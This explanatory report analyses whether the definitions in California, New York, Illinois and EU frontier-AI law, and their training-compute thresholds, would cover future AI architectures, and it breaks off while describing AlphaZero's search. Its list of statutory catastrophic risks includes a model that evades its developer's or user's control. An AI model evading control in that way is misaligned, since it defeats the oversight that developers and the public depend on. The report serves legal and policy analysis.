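# Testing legal definitions of frontier AI against future architectures

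## What do the definitions now in force say, and what would count as failure?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The duties mostly concern openness and preparation, such as publishing a safety plan, testing a model for dangerous abilities, and telling a government office when something goes wrong. Legislators did not want to burden every firm whose software includes some AI, so each law defines the models it covers. A developer whose models all fall outside the definition has no duties under that law.

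The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All four laws were written when large language models dominated AI. These programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text and write text in reply. New York's law will require a developer that releases a covered model to publish, among other things, a list of the languages it supports, which makes sense for a chatbot but is an odd requirement for a program that plans moves in a game or steers a robot arm. If those other kinds of systems become powerful enough to worry about, whether the laws cover them will depend on a few words and numerical thresholds in the definitions.

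### Models, training and compute

Mechanically, an AI *model* is a very large formula. The computer takes in numbers that stand for words, pixels or sensor readings, combines them with numbers stored in the model, and produces new numbers. The stored numbers are called *parameters*, or weights. California's statute, in the copy on Counsel Stack, defines a weight as a numerical parameter "adjusted through training" that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

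*Training* adjusts the parameters. The computer runs the formula on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. Language models learn mostly by *self-supervision*, in which the right answers come from the data itself: the computer hides the next word of a sentence, the model predicts it, and the computer compares the prediction with the real word. Developers then usually train the model further. In *fine-tuning*, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

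A *system* is the working product, such as a chatbot, which combines a model with a chat window, content filters, and perhaps a search tool and a memory of earlier conversations. A system may contain several models, and developers may build thousands of systems on the same model.

A *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^26 is ten times 10^25 and a thousand times 10^23.

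Legislators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But compute is a *proxy*, an easily measured feature that stands in for the capability or danger the legislator cares about.

### Three states, one definition

California's definition works in two steps. The first picks out a *foundation model*, which is an AI model that meets all three of these conditions:

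- "trained on a broad data set"
- "designed for generality of output"
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks"

The second step picks out a *frontier model*: a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. (Integer operations are the same arithmetic on whole numbers. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adding it all up raises difficulties of its own.)

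A model falls outside the definition if it fails any one of the conditions, however large its training run. "Trained on a broad data set" concerns what went into the model, and "designed for generality of output" concerns what the developer was trying to build. "Adaptable" concerns potential, so a model can qualify even if nobody has yet adapted it to any task. None of the three conditions measures how well the model performs. The legislature did not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". That doesn't matter for a chatbot that learned from a large part of the public internet, but whether the law covers a system that learned only from its own games, or only from the readings of its own motors, could depend entirely on what those words mean.

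The definition of "model" is also ambiguous. The statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, but most engineers would use "system" for the whole product. A court could therefore treat several components working together as one model, or it could attribute the phrase to loose drafting. The choice matters a great deal for a product assembled from many models, though not for a single language model.

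The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats California's definitions of foundation model and frontier model nearly word for word. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had no foundation-model conditions. According to Mondaq's client alert *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered smaller models made by *distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a small one with similar abilities, if the computing for that cost more than $5 million. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), she signed the amended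 version on 27 March 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* highlights the switch from a compute test to a revenue test for large developers. For unusual architectures, the new foundation-model conditions probably matter more. A game-playing program trained with 10^27 operations would have been a frontier model under the December text if the computing cost enough. The March text also requires it to meet three conditions about breadth and generality, and removes the distillation branch.

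Illinois came third. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same three conditions and the same 10^26 line. But its definitions section does not define "artificial intelligence model". It defines only "artificial intelligence", by reference to a state law on digital voices and likenesses, so California's phrase "machine-based system" does not appear in that section. The bill also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the compute line, so its drafters evidently thought those models could be dangerous too.

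The three laws therefore share the foundation-model conditions and the threshold of 10^26 operations, together called the *California formula* here. They also share a revenue threshold, which affects a developer's duties but not whether its model counts as a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a full safety framework. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a frontier model is therefore covered by the law, but has fewer duties.

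The definitions are deliberately narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as a way to target a select set of developers of the most resource-intensive models. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill's scope shrank in response to opponents. The revenue figure rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill no longer covered foundation models under the compute threshold. A gap in coverage may therefore be the legislature's deliberate choice, which should be considered before calling it a failure.

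### The European definitions

The EU's AI Act has two categories, one inside the other. The broader one is the *general-purpose AI model*, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a model that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition also mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, but the words "including where" make this a typical case rather than a requirement. The category excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The American states have no such exemption for unreleased models. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold.

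Unlike California's definition, the European one depends on what the model does now, regardless of the developer's intentions or the breadth of the training data. A model trained for one narrow job that turns out to be good at a hundred others meets the European definition but arguably fails California's, because nobody designed it for generality. A model that was meant to be general but is incompetent at nearly everything fits California's definition well enough, but not Europe's. The two definitions agree on successful language models because their developers aim for generality and achieve it.

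Article 3 sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), whose text it approved on 18 July 2025. The guidelines' "indicative criterion" is that training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. Computer code counts as text.

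The Commission gives reasons for both the compute threshold and the kinds of output it specifies. Recital 98, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Training a model of that size on a large data set takes about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also holds that models trained to generate language can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output confers such a range of abilities. This claim about how machines become intelligent was a fair summary of the evidence from language models, but it is much less certain that it holds for machines built on other principles. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and leaves room to use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) later.

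Generality can override the criterion in either direction. A model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose model if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot do a wide range of tasks, while a model that misses the criterion is one if, again exceptionally, it has both qualities. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It meets the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently. The same reasoning excludes a model that turns text into speech and one that writes songs.

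The examples are lopsided, though, because the Commission lists nine models that fall outside the category and only one that falls inside, a language model that comfortably meets the criterion. No example shows a model brought in by the exception, so a developer whose highly capable system produces no language, images or video has the principle but no comparable case. The guidelines are also not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission has committed itself to basing enforcement on its own interpretation. In a dispute, the wording of Article 3 would prevail over the guidelines' numerical threshold.

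The inner category is the *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk*, or systemic-risk model for short. A general-purpose model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3 means that it does at least as well as the leading general-purpose models have been shown to do. The standard rises as those models improve, so what counted as most advanced in 2024 no longer does in late 2026. To make the test workable, the European Commission's *Article 51* sets a compute threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. According to the Commission's account of the guidelines, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue in the notification that the model lags behind the leaders despite its compute. The Commission can also designate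 a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model.

These laws use compute thresholds in three ways. In California, 10^26 is part of the definition, so a model one operation short of it is excluded. In Article 51, exceeding 10^25 shifts the burden of argument to the provider. The 10^23 figure in the guidelines is closer to a rule of thumb.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these provisions. In Article 3, the amending regulation (on EUR-Lex) changes only point 14, on safety components, and adds two definitions of smaller companies. It makes no changes to Articles 51 to 55, and the consolidated text of Article 51, dated 27 July 2026, still has the 10^25 threshold.

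### Compute alone, and the bills in Congress

An earlier American rule, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on certain powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also contained a longer definition of a "dual-use foundation model", but coverage under the interim requirement depended on these compute thresholds. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

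The *compute-only formula* remains useful as a control. It has the same main compute threshold as the California formula but none of the conditions about data, design or adaptability. If a system meets the compute-only formula but not the California one, those conditions excluded it.

The state pattern has been the starting point in Congress. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft defines "foundation model", "frontier model" and "frontier developer", among other terms, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The main change in scope that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies is a revenue threshold for counting as a frontier developer at all, whereas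 California uses revenue only to determine which frontier developers are large.

On 23 July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they had developed as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. As introduced, the bill sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending together. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the threshold for the large tier as $50 million of revenue plus at least $1 billion of qualifying spending, and for the very large tier as $5 billion of revenue plus $10 billion of spending. Coverage would therefore depend less on the model and more on the company. Neither proposal is law, so whether a borderline system is covered today depends on the state and European definitions.

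### What failure means

A definition is *over-inclusive* when it covers a system that does not pose the risk the law is meant to address, and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out a system that does. Both depend on the law's purpose, so anyone running the test has to specify that purpose first.

The three states put theirs into the phrase *catastrophic risk*. It means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

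- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislatures excluded some risks and harms. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model made no material contribution. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a machine that kills sixty people in sixty unrelated accidents has not caused a catastrophe in the statutory sense.

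This definition limits catastrophic risk to risk from a *frontier model*. Read literally, it means that a system outside the definition of a frontier model cannot pose a catastrophic risk, whatever it does, so the law could never be under-inclusive. The European text has the same circularity, because Article 3(65) describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A usable standard would be whether a system could do one of the three listed things on the listed scale, whatever the statute would call it.

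New York's findings suggest that this test is fair to the legislators. Before defining any terms, the legislature states its concern that "advanced artificial intelligence systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". That concern is about advanced AI in general, and the legislature chose the frontier-model definition as the means of covering it.

The EU's two categories serve different purposes, so each has to be judged by its own standard. The general-purpose category mainly concerns supply chains. Many companies build products on a few models, and the Commission's guidelines explain that those companies need to understand the models to integrate them and to meet their own legal duties. A second concern is copyright in the training data. The category is meant to cover a model that hundreds of firms build on, even if the model is harmless. It would be over-inclusive if it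 covered a model that nobody could put to varied use.

The systemic-risk category concerns danger, and it is broader than the American concept. It covers significant effects on the EU market due to a model's reach, as well as actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The category rests on the theory, stated in Recital 111 and quoted on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page, that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission extends the idea to "other models that have an equivalent impact". Failing to cover a particular system might therefore be a serious failure by the European standard but not count as one by the Californian standard.

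Someone who helped write these laws might argue that a definition has not failed if it misses a system nobody has yet built, because they wrote for the models of their time and expected revision. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. This defence is reasonable, but its strength depends on how quickly a new kind of system becomes dangerous. An annual review is quick enough if that takes years, but if the dangerous version arrives within months of the first promising one, the authorities will have to work with the old wording and its gaps. Looking for those gaps in advance takes little effort either way.

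A third result, with problems of its own, is that it will be unclear whether a definition covers some systems. A cautious developer may comply when it doesn't have to, while a less cautious one with an identical system publishes nothing, and each can defend its reading of the definition.

### Running the test on an ordinary language model

The procedure is the same for any system:

1. Fix the facts: what the system learned from, what its developer meant it to do, what it can do, what it outputs, and how much compute its training took.
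2. Take each element of a definition in turn and ask whether the facts satisfy it.
3. Record the result as covered, not covered or unclear, under four tests: the California formula, the EU general-purpose category, the EU systemic-risk category and the compute-only formula.
4. Compare each result with the purpose behind that test.

Keeping the second step separate from the fourth takes some discipline, because a reader may decide that a frightening system must be covered and then interpret the definition to fit.

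In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company trains a language model on web pages, books and computer code, using 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations. The company intends the model to be a general assistant. The model answers questions, translates, summarises documents and writes working software, and other firms pay to build it into their own products in Europe and America.

The California formula covers the model. The data set is broad on any reading, and the developer intended general output, as its own marketing would show. Other firms have already adapted the model to many tasks, which satisfies the third condition, and the compute is twice the threshold. The EU general-purpose test also covers the model, which exceeds the Commission's criterion by a factor of two thousand and whose performance confirms the generality that Article 3 requires. Because models trained with more than 10^25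 operations are presumed to have high-impact capabilities, it also has systemic risk unless the company can show that it is well behind the leading models. The compute-only formula requires only a comparison with its threshold, which the model exceeds.

Now shrink the training run and keep everything else as nearly the same as possible.

| Training compute (FLOP) | California formula | EU general-purpose | EU systemic-risk | Compute-only |
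|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered, by presumption | Covered |
| 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered, by presumption | Not covered |
| 10^24 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered, unless it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| 10^22 | Not covered | Not covered, unless exceptionally general | Not covered | Not covered |

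The California formula and the compute-only formula agree in every row. For a language model of this kind, the three conditions about breadth, design and adaptability never change the result, which depends only on the compute threshold. Legislators could add these conditions to the threshold without deciding how they apply to borderline cases.

Whether any of these results is a failure depends on facts about danger that are not in the definitions. If the largest version, with its safeguards removed, can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, to an expert standard and with information not available elsewhere, then the California definition covers the kind of model it was meant to cover. If the largest version cannot do this, and cannot hack or escape its developer's control either, the definition is over-inclusive, but the added burden is modest: some reports and, for a company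 with enough revenue, a safety framework. The second row is more troubling. If better data or training gives the 4 × 10^25 version the same dangerous ability, the EU's law covers it but California's does not. That would be a familiar kind of under-inclusion, which a lower compute threshold would fix. The definition's wording would have to change to cover a system that trains with ten times the compute but falls outside because nobody can call its data broad or its purpose general.

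## How is training compute counted, and what does a fixed threshold catch and miss?

For an ordinary language model, training compute decides almost every result. No instrument measures it directly, so the developer has to estimate it. Before that, someone has to decide which computations count toward the total.

### Two ways to estimate it

California's statute sets a threshold but gives no method for calculating training compute. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two. Providers may use either method or their own, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. They must make the estimate before the main training run starts, so some of the inputs are forecasts.

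The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak speed the chips actually reach. It is well below 1 because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its documentation reports 200,000 hours (7.2 × 10^8 seconds) of use on A100 chips, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU). The Commission multiplies this by a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The result is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If the Commission had assumed 40%, the result would have been 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold.

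The newer H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. By the same formula, 100,000 of them at 50% utilisation would need about 23 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. For a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model in the annex has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens,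 for a total of about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This puts it above the EU's general-purpose threshold, even though the larger model is below it.

Only the second formula assumes that the model is a *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all large language models. It also assumes that the model is dense, meaning that every parameter helps to process every token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so using the full parameter count overestimates the compute. The Commission also offers a more general version, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass and works for any neural network trained in the usual way.

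The hardware formula assumes only that the chips have a known peak speed in FLOP per second. It doesn't depend on the model's design, so it is the safer choice for an unfamiliar architecture. But it includes everything the chips did during the period, including any work the law excludes.

The permitted error matters near a threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that providers report the results of both methods. A large difference between the two results would suggest a mistake or a false report.

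### What goes into the total

Article 51 refers to the *cumulative* amount of computation used for training. Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly updates the parameters during the main training run or later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The count also includes the compute used to generate *synthetic data*, meaning training examples that a model produces, if the data are not publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. A developer that merges the weights of older models, or starts training from an older model's weights, adds the compute used to produce those weights.

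The Commission also lists computation that providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- evaluations and *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which examine the model without improving it
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them
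- training the parent model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as *reward models*, which score another model's outputs, and *value functions*, which estimate how well an attempt at a task is going
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory

Some of these exclusions cover a lot of work that affects how good the final model is. Big AI companies use much of their compute on experiments to find the best training recipe before a long run, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. A company that uses a lot of compute on experiments could therefore end up with a better model and a lower official compute count.

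Distillation makes a larger gap. Suppose a company has a model with a trillion parameters that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses this model to write a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. It then trains a small model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and nine trillion others, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's cumulative total is 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the systemic-risk threshold, even if it has learned most of what made the large one dangerous. The total includes a model's training compute when its weights are copied, but not when another model is trained on its outputs. New York's abandoned distillation branch would have covered some models like this.

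The Commission uses the cumulative count for the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, it uses a narrower count that includes only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. The two counts are close for a language model that learns mostly from internet text, but they can differ greatly for a system that makes its own training data, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

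California uses a single count that includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its main run has finished. The statute does not mention synthetic data, reward models or distillation, so developers have to decide whether that work is part of training. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to update a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate private data for it. The Commission's method counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but in California the model is above the threshold only if generating the data counts as training.

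The statute also doesn't specify how large a modification must be to count as "material". California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, was more exact about fine-tuning. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a separate covered model. A model fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original.

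### Computation that the thresholds leave out

The computation a model performs each time it answers a question, called *inference*, is not training under either law. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that the total for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If it writes a trillion tokens a day, it reaches 10^26 operations in 500 days.

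Heavy use does not make a model more capable, so there is good reason to leave most inference out of the count. *Reasoning models* are harder to deal with because they work through a problem at length before answering and tend to do better with more computation. A company can therefore gain capability by using more computation for each answer instead of for training. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules as a result. The computing capacity for running models is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much in a year as its raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

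Training now involves a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task before the developer updates its parameters. The chips do much the same work as when the model answers a customer, but the EU's cumulative count depends on whether the output is used in training. Erben and colleagues expect the boundary between training and inference to become harder to draw, and an agent that keeps learning after release would make it harder still. They also warn that any fixed accounting rule gives developers an incentive to choose designs that keep the official count low.

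The EU and California also count different kinds of arithmetic. The AI Act counts only operations that involve floating-point numbers, while California counts "integer or floating-point operations." The Commission tells providers to count floating-point operations equally whatever their precision, so a developer cannot halve its total by storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16. But arithmetic on whole numbers does not count toward the EU total at any precision.

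The difference has little effect now, because developers train nearly all large models with floating-point numbers and use integers mainly to run finished models more cheaply. If someone learned to train a large model with integers, the model could take 10^27 operations to train and have an EU count close to zero. The EU could still classify it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities, but the compute presumption would not apply.

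Some experimental hardware performs neither kind of operation. An *analog* chip can store a parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and where wires join, their currents add up. The chip thus multiplies and adds without representing any number as digits. *Photonic* chips do similar calculations with light. *Neuromorphic* chips imitate nerve cells, which send each other brief pulses and do most of their work when a pulse arrives.

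Engineers usually rate analog and photonic chips in equivalent operations, counting one multiplication and one addition as two, so that buyers can compare them with digital chips. The Commission's hardware formula would still give a compute figure if H were set to this equivalent rating. For neuromorphic chips, engineers often count *synaptic operations*, roughly one for each pulse that crosses a connection. Synaptic operations have no fixed conversion to FLOP.

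A court could read the thresholds in two ways when a model is trained entirely on analog hardware. Article 51 refers to an amount of computation "measured in" floating-point operations, and California's definition refers to a "quantity of computing power" expressed in integer or floating-point operations. The court could treat the operation as a unit into which other kinds of computation can be converted. It could also read the text literally and count only the operations actually performed, which would give the model a count of zero. This gap is mostly theoretical for now, because analog chips have mainly been used for research and for running small models.

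### How quickly a fixed threshold drifts

Epoch AI, an AI research nonprofit, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold that equals the compute of the largest training run when it is set will be one tenth of the largest run's compute after 17 months and one hundredth after just under three years.

When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first known to pass it, in February 2025. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but developers often don't publish their figures, so there may be larger runs.

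By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where a developer published too little information, Epoch inferred the compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP is almost certainly much higher now.

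Two forecasts estimate how much the number of models above compute thresholds will rise. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from trends in investment, chip performance and the number of models released. It covers only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts the number of models above the EU's threshold.

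| Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Forecast number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | Start of 2030 | About 235 (61 to 528 across scenarios) | Epoch AI |

The EU's code of practice for systemic-risk models was drafted on the assumption that it would concern 5 to 15 companies. That was about right in mid-2025, when the 33 models on Epoch's list came from a dozen developers. The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models, since each company releases several. Even so, it is hard to see how a hundred or more models could all be among the "most advanced", which the systemic-risk category is meant to cover.

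Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether it is meant to show regulators what is coming next or to catch every model with a given level of ability. It should rise with the largest training runs for the first purpose but fall for the second, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts that improvement at the equivalent of doubling compute every nine months, or a sixteenfold increase in three years. If the trend has held, 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieve roughly what 1.6 × 10^26 would have achieved in late 2023. The larger figure is about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model Google announced that year. A model far behind today's leaders could therefore still do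 things that worried legislators when they wrote the laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's policy working group that a fixed threshold might come to cover too much, too little, or both at once.

The Commission can change the EU's threshold by *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation. California's annual review leads only to a recommendation, and the legislature has to pass any change. Erben and colleagues proposed raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, because they thought 10^25 would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

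### The dispute over a federal threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to what he described as its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, writing that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, saying that the leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times as much, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

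Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also criticises the bill for setting no standards for the outside evaluators who would check the models. Neither complaint is about compute, and a low threshold would not resolve them, because it brings more models under a law without strengthening the law's requirements.

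Sacks is probably right that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover many more companies over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore cost something like ten million dollars at the time, and it costs less now, so a well-funded start-up could afford one. But models trained with 10^25 FLOP aren't necessarily safe just because the leading models use much more, since developers can achieve more and more with the same amount of compute. To limit the burden on small companies, Congress could keep the low compute threshold and add a revenue test, as the states have done for their heaviest duties.

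### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms, and their main argument is practical. A developer knows its training compute early, an outsider can check the figure without seeing the model's inner workings, and the cost of a large run keeps universities and most small firms below the threshold. Erben and colleagues, who build on earlier work by Heim and Koessler, consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release for what it will be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes expert staff, while comparing its compute with a threshold takes a regulator almost no effort, so a threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to test.

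This defence suits the EU better than California, because the EU's threshold only creates a presumption. Erben and colleagues argue that, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, the compute test does not have to be perfect. In California, a developer above the threshold cannot gain an exemption by showing that its model is harmless, and no official can designate a dangerous model below it.

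The evidence that compute predicts capability also comes mostly from language models. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next token. Compute also predicts average scores across many tests reasonably well, but it does not reliably predict performance on any single task. A system that plans moves or controls a robot may not predict text at all, and there is little experience of such systems at this scale. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in game-playing, biology and audio generation, and found none that had been publicly disclosed.

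## Would an AlphaZero-style planner be covered?

Game-playing programs are the best-documented alternative to language models. The most influential is AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind announced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. In May 2017, a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, 3–0. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), even that version combined reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a model imitates known right answers.

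### How AlphaZero works

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The *policy* assigns a probability to each possible move, as a first guess at which moves are good. The *value* is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the game's result.

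AlphaZero does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first explores how the game might continue, using a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The tree starts at the current position and branches with each possible move. In each simulation, the program walks down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and adds the resulting value to the record of every move along the path. At each branch it follows the move with the highest score:

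Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value found so far after this move.
- P is the probability that the policy gives the move.
- N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move.
- k is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is.

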